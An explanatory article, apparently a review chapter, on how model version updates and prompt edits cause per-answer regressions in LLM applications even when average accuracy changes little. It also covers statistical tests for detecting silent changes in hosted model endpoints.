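The published results include 17 steps between neighboring versions in a family. In five of them, accuracy rose with one method, UMBRELA or EXAM, and fell with the other in both collections, although EXAM's change was below 0.1 points in one of the five. Two methods are too few to show how common such reversals are for prompts in general, and these two differ far more than two drafts of one prompt usually do.

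Yu and colleagues then counted negative flips, which they call regressions. With UMBRELA, the rate was 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash and 28.0% from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. The 28.0% must be a share of all passages, although they describe it as a share of the older model's correct grades. GPT-4o Mini graded at most 60.3% of passages correctly, and losing 28.0% of those would lower accuracy by at most 16.9 points, but accuracy fell by at least 20.2. As a share of all passages, 28.0% means that GPT-5 Mini misgraded nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

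### Why the rubric breaks more often, and why going back also breaks things

For most updates, EXAM regressed more than UMBRELA. In the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, for example, the regression rate was 11.5% for EXAM and 4.8% for UMBRELA. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small change in the model has more chances to alter the result when a method has many steps. If a grade depended on ten independent steps and an update had a 1% chance of changing each, the chance of at least one change would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. This is an upper limit on the chance that the grade changes, because not every changed step would alter it.

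Their analysis of the errors supports the idea. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash models on thousands of regressions and classify the errors. In 18.3% of the EXAM regressions, the newer model's reasoning was sound but its score contradicted that reasoning, compared with 0.6% for UMBRELA. Another 33.3% of the EXAM regressions occurred because the newer model graded a marginally relevant passage as completely irrelevant. With UMBRELA, the most common error was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail. The classifier was one of the models under study, which is a weakness, but the researchers checked 50 of its decisions by hand and found them consistent with their own.

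Simple prompts are not always safer in an upgrade. In the move to GPT-5 Mini, UMBRELA lost correct grades on 28.0% of all passages, while EXAM, with its rubric, lost them on only 11.5%. The researchers suggest that explicit steps keep grading more stable when a model's behavior changes a lot. EXAM also had fewer correct grades to lose, but that explains only part of the difference. It lost at most 30% of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, while UMBRELA lost nearly half.

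Returning to the older model can break answers as well. When the researchers moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 with UMBRELA, 6.7% of passages went from right to wrong. When they moved back, 21.8% did. The two figures are linked, because the passages that break on the way back are those that the upgrade had fixed:

regressions on going back − regressions on upgrading = net gain from the upgrade = 21.8 − 6.7 = 15.1 points.

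Even a bad upgrade improves some answers, and rolling it back undoes those improvements. GPT-5 Mini corrected about 7% of the passages and broke 28.0%, so returning to GPT-4o Mini would break that 7% again. In the shop's earlier release, 16 questions became right and 12 became wrong, so restoring the old release would fix the 12 and break the 16. A customer who started using the bot after the release will experience the rollback as a regression.

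Chance probably accounts for some of the smaller rates. The researchers graded the 2019 collection three times with each Gemini Flash model, and the share of exact matches varied by less than 0.1 points. The average is stable, but individual grades may still vary because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The 2.3% rate between Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 could therefore include passages that would have changed grade on a second run of the same model. Chance could not produce a rate of 28.0% with a fall in accuracy of more than 20 points.

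### Whether anyone can predict which answers will break

If a team knew in advance which answers an update would break, it could send those requests to the old model or to a person. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in the models' behavior. They studied six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They treated the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because it was such a large improvement.

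The researchers tested whether negative flips happen on questions that the old model found difficult and answered correctly by luck. To do this, they checked whether the old model was less confident in the answers that later broke. They scored each warning sign by the probability that it ranks a random negative flip as riskier than a random answer that stayed right, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Low confidence scored between 0.74 and 0.84 on a large multiple-choice test, but between 0.44 and 0.64 on a small programming test. This suggests that an update can break programming answers even when the old model's confidence gave no warning.

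The new model's confidence predicted negative flips better on multiple-choice questions, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85. But this test covered only questions the old model had answered correctly, and a team usually doesn't know which those are in live traffic. Without that filter, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Confidence is also low on some questions both models get wrong, which are not negative flips.

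For longer answers, the researchers compared the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text. If *y* is the new model's answer, the measure is

likelihood drift = NLL_old(*y*) − NLL_new(*y*),

where NLL is the average negative log-probability per token. A high value means that the answer is much less probable under the old model than under the new one. This helped most often on programming and harder mathematics. On one programming test, for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, it scored 0.80, against 0.75 for the new model's confidence. On simple mathematics it was often close to guessing. No measure was best for every task or every update, and combining several seldom improved on the best single one.

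Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This fixed some negative flips but also lost some of the new model's improvements. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a programming test with 164 problems. They chose the warning sign for that case after seeing the results, so a team that had to choose beforehand might do worse.

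The method has little immediate use for hosted models. Many of the measures need access to a model's internal calculations, which vendors do not provide, and teams cannot send requests back to the old model once the vendor has retired it. For most teams, running their own test questions on both models is still the practical way to find out which answers an update breaks.

### Negative flips from prompt edits alone

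A change of prompt can also break answers while the average improves. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, kept the model fixed and changed only the prompt. They used a prompt optimizer, a program that rewrites a prompt, tests it on examples and uses the results to write the next version. In their experiment, GPT-5 rewrote each prompt up to three times, and either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1 Mini answered the questions at a temperature of 0. They then compared the original and final prompts on test questions that the optimizer had not seen:

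| Task | Model | Questions | Newly right | Newly wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 |
| Law of hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Law of hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Following format rules | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 |
| Removing private details | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 |

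On the hearsay questions, the net change was only one answer with each model, but 17 answers changed with one model and 13 with the other. Across all the runs that ended with an edited prompt, 59 of 942 answers (6.3%) went from right to wrong, and 101 went from wrong to right. In the toxicity experiment, where only the model changed, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. The tasks differ too much to compare the two rates, but both are high enough that a few newly wrong answers are not enough to identify the cause.

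A single rewrite of a prompt can change a model's behavior sharply. For GPT-4o-mini on hearsay, the first rewrite cut accuracy on the 25 questions used for selecting a prompt from 68% to 44%. The second raised it to 72% and the third to 80%. But on the 49 unseen questions, the final prompt scored 69.4%, slightly less than the original's 71.4%. Across 17 edited prompts, the average gain was 7.9 points on the selection questions and 5.2 on unseen ones. A team that tests a prompt on the questions used to write it will therefore tend to overestimate its accuracy, and may later blame a model update when live results are worse.

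Some of the flips are probably random, since Mitra and Mahmud found that some answers changed when they reran unchanged prompts, even at a temperature of 0. But chance is a poor explanation for the results on format rules and private details, where 22 answers became right and only two became wrong.

The researchers also tested whether the optimizer is more careful when told which answers its previous edit fixed and broke. They ran it ten times on the hearsay questions, five with this information and five without. The information reduced the average number of changed answers per round from 5.2 to 3.1, but accuracy on unseen questions fell by more than five points either way. The edits were no smaller with the information. In the second round, they changed an average of 2.0 of the prompt's five sections, compared with 1.6 without it.

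### Prompts tuned on one model and run on another

Improvements made to a prompt on one model may be lost when the model changes, which some researchers call "model drifting". In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) measured how well tuned prompts transfer between models from several vendors. They used chess puzzles, which have known solutions and are still hard for many models. For each of eight models, they used six prompt optimizers to improve a one-line instruction to find the best move, with 559 puzzles for tuning and another 559 for testing.

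Optimization helped some models much more than others. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.30% of puzzles solved to an average of 33.87% with the best optimizer. No optimizer improved the average for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers took the best prompt for each model except Luna and ran it unchanged on the seven other models. Of these 49 combinations, 31 solved more puzzles than with the one-line instruction, 16 solved fewer, and two showed no change.

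Flash Lite's prompt had helped its own model most, but it was among the least portable and made five of the seven other models worse. In a crossed test of the one-line and tuned prompts on Flash Lite and any of these five models, the interaction would be so large that the tuned prompt would help Flash Lite and hurt the other model. The most portable prompt came from Jev 1.13, a weak model that selects from the legal moves instead of writing text. That prompt improved all seven other models, by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.59% of puzzles with Jev's prompt, compared with an average of 16.28% with the best optimizer run on DeepSeek itself.

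Most of the 31 gains and 16 losses are not clearly different from zero, and 0.18 points is one puzzle in 559. The researchers marked improvements as significant without correcting for the large number of tests, so some of these are probably due to chance. They also chose each model's best prompt by its score on the test puzzles, which exaggerates the prompt's gain on that model. This selection may explain part of the contrast between large gains on that model and smaller ones on others, but it does not explain why a prompt would do worse than a single line of instructions on five other models.

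A "gain" in this experiment also means only that the prompt beat the one-line instruction. The prompt may still do worse than one tuned for the new model, so a team can lose performance by keeping a prompt that showed a gain.

### What may explain the difference

The kind of tuning probably matters. The optimizers in the chess experiment that only add solved examples had very different effects on different models, while one that only rewrites the instructions had milder effects:

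| Prompt | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction | 26.30% | 31.72% |
| Rewritten instructions (COPRO) | 29.10% | 30.95% |
| Added examples (BootstrapFewShot) | 32.38% | 23.20% |

Each model received its own tuned prompt, so the table is not a strict crossed test. But adding examples raised Flash Lite's score by 6.1 points and lowered Luna's by 8.5. The four optimizers that helped Flash Lite most could all add examples, and examples made up about 78% of the text in the prompts that the best of these optimizers produced for it. Such prompts may help a model that lacks its own method and disrupt one that already has a method, though Lesort and colleagues did not test this explanation.

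The task may matter because it determines what a prompt can contribute. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiment, the largest gains came on removing private details and following format rules, where a prompt can explain what the team wants. On competition mathematics, where success depends on whether the model can solve the problem, the model solved one fewer problem with the edited prompt. An instruction that explains the team's wishes should help any model that can follow it, but one that corrects a particular model's habit has no such general value. This distinction fits the results on unstated requirements, but none of these researchers sorted instructions this way and tested each group on several models.

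A prompt that helps with one task may not help with a similar one either. Lesort and colleagues took prompts that had improved three models' performance on chess puzzles and tested them in short games from standard opening positions. The average quality of the moves did not improve significantly. If the shop tunes its prompt on short refund questions, it can't assume the prompt will help in long conversations about refunds, even on the same model.

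Finally, a prompt may transfer better between models that react to text in similar ways. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured this similarity for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. In their main test, a model read a passage and answered a true-or-false question about it. The researchers recorded its leaning toward "true",

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false),

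and then deleted one sentence at a time from the passage, question or instructions. The effect of a sentence is ℓ with the full prompt minus ℓ without that sentence. Each deletion is a small prompt change, so different effects on two models amount to an interaction.

The statistic r² measures the share of the variation in one model's figures that a straight-line relationship with another model's figures can explain. The median r² across pairs of models was 0.718 for the answers themselves, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. Repeated measurements of the sentence effects gave an r² of at least 0.913, so random variation was not the main reason models agreed less on those effects. Two models can therefore agree on most answers and still react differently to the same edit.

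The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 overstates the contrast. Models agree partly because most of them get the right answer. The two medians were 0.498 and 0.428 for questions whose answer was "true", and 0.407 and 0.429 for those whose answer was "false". Many deletions also removed facts from the passage instead of instructions. The result is good evidence that models react differently to changes in their input, but it does not measure how large the difference is for the instructions that a team typically edits.

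### From different vendors to successive versions

When a model is retired, most teams move to a newer model from the same vendor, and it seems reasonable to expect fewer surprises than from switching vendors. Some of the evidence supports this. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters, were the most similar pair in the study by Chlenski and colleagues, with an r² of 0.956 for answers and 0.826 for the effects of deleted sentences. The low regression rate between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash also supports it.

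But models from the same vendor do not reliably behave alike. In the same study, GPT-4o's answers were slightly closer to those of Meta's Llama 3.3 (0.852) than to those of GPT-4.1 (0.838), from the same vendor. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, also within one vendor's range, eliminated nearly half of the correct UMBRELA grades. Yu and colleagues observed that minor releases tended to be more stable than new generations, but Yang and colleagues found large losses on some unstated requirements between two GPT-4o snapshots less than three months apart.

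Experiments across vendors also measure something different from what users notice in an upgrade. In the chess experiment, a tuned prompt transfers if it beats a simple one on the new model. In an upgrade, users notice whether the new model beats the old one when both use the tuned prompt. With the one-line instruction, GPT-4o Mini solved 5.84% of the puzzles and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 31.72%. A prompt tuned for the older model could therefore score several points below the one-line instruction on the newer model, and the application would still improve greatly. The team would discover this loss only by trying another prompt on the new model.

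When the new model is about as capable as the old one, there is no such large gain to hide the loss from a badly suited prompt, so a visible regression is more likely. The 16 losses in 49 chess combinations show that a tuned prompt can do harm on a model it was not tuned for. They can't be used to estimate the probability of harm in the next upgrade, because the models in that experiment differ in vendor, size and ability, and the prompts had a single narrow purpose. The same model family's record on similar work is a better guide, although the GPT Mini results show that even this can change from one generation to the next.

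## Repeated measurement of hosted models under a fixed prompt

In controlled experiments, researchers choose which model versions to compare. A team with a live application often has a more basic question, which is whether the service it calls today is the same one it called last month. The simplest way to find out is to keep the prompt, the settings and the test questions as they were, send them again, and compare the scores. Nothing has changed on the team's side, so any difference beyond chance must come from the vendor's:

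Y(old prompt, later) − Y(old prompt, earlier) = combined effect of a new model version and a changed serving layer, plus chance.

Repeatedly measuring a hosted model under a fixed prompt gives the crossed test's model effect under the old prompt, combined with any effect from changes in the serving layer. The comparison works even when the vendor doesn't announce a change.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

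In July 2023, when many users already believed that ChatGPT was getting worse, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI sold both versions as dated snapshots, so the comparison shows how an application's model would have changed if its alias had moved from the March snapshot to the June one. It is not evidence that OpenAI altered a pinned model.

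The researchers sent each version the same prompts at a temperature of 0.1. The revised paper covers eight tasks, and on seven of them GPT-4's results changed by more than four points:

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
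| Opinion survey | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia passages | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Programming problems | Passed the tests as sent | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The score on the eighth task, a set of visual puzzles, improved by about two points. GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. For example, its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

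Chance explains little of this change. GPT-3.5 answered 27% of the opinion survey questions differently in June than in March, but two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. As in the experiments on negative flips, changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the averages. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical exam fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

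### How the choice of test numbers made the drop look larger

In the first version of the paper, which had only four tasks, Chen and colleagues reported a much larger drop in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes, from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with these figures, and other news outlets declared that ChatGPT was becoming stupider.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 test numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers instead, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. They argued that neither version could tell primes from composites, and that only the default guess had changed.

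Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test, which gave the revised figures of 84.0% and 51.1%. With a mixed set,

accuracy = share of primes × accuracy on primes + share of composites × accuracy on composites.

The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite (the paper prints 99.7%, but the two figures it adds give 98.7%). Its accuracy was therefore 2.4% on primes, as before, and 99.8% on composites, for an average of 51.1%. If the March version's accuracy on primes was still 97.6%, its accuracy on composites must have been 70.4% for the two to average 84.0%.

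The March version scored 70.4% on composites in Chen and colleagues' test but got almost none right in Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5, which is clear from the last digit, and the paper reports that the March version recognized such numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30 to rule out this shortcut. A model that checked the last digit and called nearly everything else prime would produce both results, although neither team tested this directly.

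The March version's written reasoning fits this account. It often listed the possible divisors correctly and then, without doing the divisions, asserted that none of them divided the number. When it did divide, it could make mistakes, such as reporting a remainder for 4,323 ÷ 3, which is exactly 1,441.

A shop could make the same mistake with its own test set. If every test customer is entitled to a refund, a bot that approves all requests gets a perfect score, and a stricter new model appears much worse.

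### An instruction that stopped working

The prompt also contributed to the fall in GPT-4's score. Chen and colleagues had used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to think step by step so that it writes out intermediate steps before answering. The March version wrote out the steps, and its replies to the prime-number questions averaged 638 characters, but the June version mostly answered only "yes" or "no", and its replies averaged 3.9 characters.

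To measure the effect, the researchers ran the same questions with and without the instruction. They did this for the prime numbers and also for the happy numbers. A number is happy if replacing it again and again by the sum of its squared digits leads to 1, as with 13, which gives 1 + 9 = 10 and then 1 + 0 = 1. The models had to count how many happy numbers lay in a short interval. The results contain four crossed tests:

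| Model and task | Prompt | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, primes | Plain | 59.6% | 51.0% | −8.6 |
| | Step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 |
| GPT-4, happy numbers | Plain | 27.0% | 32.0% | +5.0 |
| | Step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% | −48.4 |
| GPT-3.5, primes | Plain | 50.5% | 60.4% | +9.9 |
| | Step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% | +26.6 |
| GPT-3.5, happy numbers | Plain | 32.2% | 27.6% | −4.6 |
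| | Step by step | 30.6% | 48.2% | +17.6 |

For GPT-4, the interaction was −24.3 points on primes and −53.4 on happy numbers. For GPT-3.5, it was +16.7 and +22.2. On happy numbers, a team using the plain prompt would have reported that GPT-4 improved slightly and GPT-3.5 declined, while a team using the step-by-step prompt would have reported that GPT-4 declined and GPT-3.5 improved. Repeating a measurement with one fixed prompt therefore shows how an update affected results with that prompt, and it can be badly misleading about the model in general.

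The happy-number questions are better evidence than the prime-number questions that GPT-4 lost a useful ability. A guess about a prime number is right half the time, whereas the happy-number questions had answers from 0 to 4. The June version answered "one" most of the time and was right on about a third of the questions. If "one" was the correct answer to about a third of them, always giving a different fixed answer could not have been right on much more than two-thirds. The March version was right on 83.6%, so at least part of its score must have come from doing the calculation.

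### Formatting, and the difference between capability and behavior

Code from a new model release may fail a test because the reply includes a few extra characters, even if the previous release's code ran. For the programming task, Chen and colleagues sent each reply unedited to the automatic judge of LeetCode, a site with practice problems. The June versions of both models put formatting marks meant for web pages around their code, although the prompt asked for only the code. The judge can't run those marks, so it rejected the replies.

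Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this scoring penalized an attempt to be helpful and ignored whether the code itself was correct. In the revised paper, the researchers removed the extra text and scored the code again:

| Scoring | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply as sent | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Extra text removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

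GPT-4's score fell 42 points for an application that runs the reply directly but rose 18 points for one whose harness strips the marks first. Both results are valid, and they show that the harness, like the prompt, can interact with a model update.

An update can also fix this kind of mismatch. The questions about Wikipedia ran through LangChain, an open-source framework that requires the model's replies to be in a fixed format. In one example, the March version of GPT-4 found the right answer but didn't follow the format, so LangChain returned an error. The June version's 37.8% may therefore be due as much to better formatting as to better research.

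Some of GPT-4's apparent failures to follow instructions were equally superficial. When the prompt asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalized the word, so a parser that ignored case would have accepted the answer.

GPT-4 also got worse at following some combined instructions, which is a less superficial problem. When it was asked only to add a comma to each word, remove quotation marks or capitalize letters, its success rate changed by no more than four points between versions. When it was asked to remove quotation marks and add commas together, the rate fell by 24 points. A team that tests each instruction in its prompt separately could miss such a loss.

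Narayanan and Kapoor's broader criticism was that the paper measured behavior, but the press took its results as evidence about capability. A model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a given prompt. They argued that models acquire their capabilities in the long, expensive first stage of training, which vendors never repeat for an existing model, and that the cheaper fine-tuning afterward mostly changes behavior. In lecture slides from October 2023, they concluded that the study contained no evidence of lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to bring the capability out.

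The distinction suggests to a developer where to look for a repair. If the model still has the capability, a new prompt or a more tolerant parser may recover it. The code results support this, since removing a few characters turned a loss into a gain. For the happy number task, Chen and colleagues did not publish a search for a prompt that would make the June version show its work again, so it is unclear from their data whether one would have restored the 83.6%. The critics conceded that the distinction is little comfort to users whose prompts have stopped working.

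### A shift under a pinned snapshot

OpenAI itself described the March and June versions of GPT-4 as different models. Teams pin a model version to avoid this kind of change, but Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found by accident that pinning may not always prevent it.

Himmelreich was repeating an earlier study of how OpenAI's models answer moral dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it toward one person instead. The prompt referred to the problem by name, asked "Should I pull the lever?", and requested a yes or no and the number of deaths. He sent it 1,000 times on March 5, 2026 to the pinned snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. Nine days later, he sent the identical prompt to the same snapshot another 100 times:

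| GPT-4o's reply | March 5 | March 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30.3% | 14% |
| No | 20.7% | 17% |
| Discussed the problem without choosing | 35.3% | 48% |
| Refused | 13.7% | 21% |

If the probability of a "yes" had been the same on both dates, and the requests independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries. The replies within each session were stable. When Himmelreich split the first session into quarters, the share of "yes" stayed between 30.0% and 30.4%. Four random batches of 250 would usually differ by several points, so this close agreement is a reason to be cautious about treating the requests as independent.

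A third measurement comes from the original study, which used the same snapshot, prompt and default settings in late 2024. In that study, 41.5% of the replies were "yes" and only 1.7% were refusals.

Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or elsewhere in the serving layer. The replies are consistent with this, because most of the lost "yes" answers became refusals or evasions rather than "no" answers. The API also reported the same model version on both dates. But he had not recorded the `system_fingerprint`, a field in OpenAI's replies that identifies the backend configuration. A different fingerprint in the second session would have strengthened his explanation, though a new configuration does not necessarily alter the answers. If the fingerprint had stayed the same, he would have needed another explanation.

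The shift was also confined to one case. Himmelreich ran four models on two dilemmas on both dates, and in the other seven combinations the share of "yes" answers moved by at most 5.2 points. GPT-4o almost never said "yes" on either date when asked whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The result shows that the same snapshot can answer one prompt differently within nine days, and that this change can't be detected from the model name in the records. It does not show that pinned models are generally unstable, or that OpenAI changed the weights. The trolley prompt was probably susceptible to a shift because GPT-4o already answered it in some runs and declined in others.

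The wording affected the answers far more than the date did. On March 14, when Himmelreich described the scenario in full instead of naming it, GPT-4o said "yes" every time. A version of the prompt that asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" produced 14% "yes" answers on March 14, the same as the original wording that day. If he had compared it with the March 5 results for the original wording, he would have concluded that swapping the two words lowered the share of "yes" answers by 16 points.

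### Testing whether an endpoint has changed

Repeating an application's own tests can reveal a change that matters to that application, but it requires many requests and a way to grade the replies. Other researchers have tested only whether an endpoint, the address at which a vendor serves a model, still produces the same distribution of outputs, which requires no grading. They use two-sample tests, in which the tester collects a reference sample of outputs and a later sample, then calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the distribution had not changed.

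Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole replies. In their main setup, the tester sends 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collects ten replies of up to 50 tokens for each prompt at a temperature of 1. The test measures the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, is

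MMD = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

If two replies from the same sample match in 6 positions on average, in each sample, and a reply from one sample matches a reply from the other in 4 on average, the statistic before scaling is 6 + 6 − (2 × 4) = 4. If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the statistic is close to zero. To judge whether 4 is large, the tester can shuffle all the replies into two random groups, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give at least 4.

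With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the changes Gao and colleagues deliberately made to open models. These included storing the weights at lower precision and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test seldom detected a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. But it usually detected fine-tuning after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

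A reply of 50 tokens is an indirect way to observe a model, because each token is a random draw from probabilities that the tester can't see. Some APIs also return the logarithms of these probabilities for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them directly. Their prompt is the single letter "x", and they request one token of output. They repeat the request and average the log-probability of each token in the reference sample (*a*) and in the later one (*b*). With *n* tokens, the statistic is the average gap:

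S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|.

For example, if one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.40 to −1.20, S is (0.12 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.16. Rounding on busy machines makes the log-probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers again use shuffling to decide whether S is unusual. Changes to a model's weights usually affect all of its outputs a little, so a meaningless prompt can reveal them.

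This method works only where the vendor returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded did so. A third method avoids this limit by using only the output token. Himmelreich's trolley prompt happened to be one to which GPT-4o gave several kinds of reply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) deliberately look for prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the reply. They call these prompts border inputs.

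The temperature formula shows why ties are useful. With two candidate tokens whose scores differ by *d*, the probability of the higher one is 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)). Suppose the scores are tied and a change to the weights moves them apart by 0.01. At T = 1, the probability goes from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge sample to notice. At T = 0.001, it goes from 50% to 99.995%, and a few requests are enough to detect the change. If one token had already been ahead by a full point, the tester would see it win every time at the low temperature, both before and after the change.

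The method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), has three steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Choose five of these border inputs and send each one 50 times to record the reference shares of its tokens.
3. At each later check, send each border input three times and compare the shares with the reference.

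A token that appears in one sample and never in the other is enough in theory to reveal a change, but the researchers use the total variation distance, ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|, where *p_i* and *q_i* are token *i*'s shares before and after, and average it over the five prompts. If two tokens each made up half of the reference sample and one now appears all three times, the distance is ½ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Even if the model has not changed, such a prompt will give three identical answers a quarter of the time, but all five prompts would do so at once only about once in a thousand checks.

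The methods differ greatly in price and sensitivity. The costs below are Chauvin and colleagues' estimates for hourly monitoring at the price of GPT-4.1:

| Test | What the tester needs from the API | Cost per year | Smallest change detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text of the replies | $146 | One pass of fine-tuning (42 steps), more than half the time |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of the top tokens | $0.14 | One step of fine-tuning |
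| B3IT | First token of the reply, at temperature 0 | $2.20 | One step of fine-tuning |

In the fine-tuning experiments behind the last two rows, one step means one update of the weights on a single conversation. The researchers measured sensitivity by the probability that a changed model gets a higher statistic than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. B3IT scored 0.87 for a single step. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which makes much smaller changes to a model. The test models had at most 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply exactly to the largest commercial models.

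A single audit with Model Equality Testing is affordable. Gao and colleagues paid less than $1 for each set of prompts, even at the most expensive endpoint. Teams can run it on their own application's prompts, while the other two tests use prompts unrelated to the application. B3IT may become harder to use as vendors withdraw the temperature setting.

### Changes on commercial services

With an open model, a tester can compare a vendor's endpoint with the weights that the developer published. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues did this for 31 endpoints from nine companies serving four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and 16-bit versions of the published weights, and 11 endpoints did. Some differed widely. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B, for example, was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of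 Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, also co-founded Together AI, and it states that no provider saw the results before publication.

That audit tests whether an endpoint matches its label, but a team investigating a regression needs to know whether the endpoint changed on a particular date. To detect such changes, Chauvin and colleagues used log-probabilities to check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints over a combined 42.8 years of monitoring, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied widely between providers. It was 2.2 a year at Fireworks, but they found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years, when the average rate would have produced about six.

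Those figures are more likely to be too low than too high, because the researchers counted a change only if the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded a fixed minimum. They had no independent record of changes to check the figures against. They asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

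Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT on 53 endpoints and found eight lasting changes, one of which has outside confirmation. That change was on an endpoint for `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3`. Together AI stated in its public changelog that it had begun sending requests for that model to a different one, with 14 billion parameters. Customers could have learned of the switch from the changelog but not from their own code.

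The 53 endpoints were not typical of the services that most teams use. In their broader search for border inputs, the researchers excluded all models above a modest price and found at least one border input on 78% of the remaining 131 endpoints. The method failed on some reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, because the API hid that work, including the first token.

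### From a detected change to a cause

A positive result from any of these tests shows that the distribution of outputs has changed, but not what the vendor did. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately treat new weights, a new system prompt and new hardware as the same kind of event, since each can affect an application. In one of their cases, the names of the returned tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which they attribute to a superficial change in the software that converts tokens to text.

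The test also does not show that the application got worse. A method that can detect one step of fine-tuning will flag changes that no customer could notice. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences on a programming test. Two endpoints can also be far apart and equally bad if they fail in different ways.

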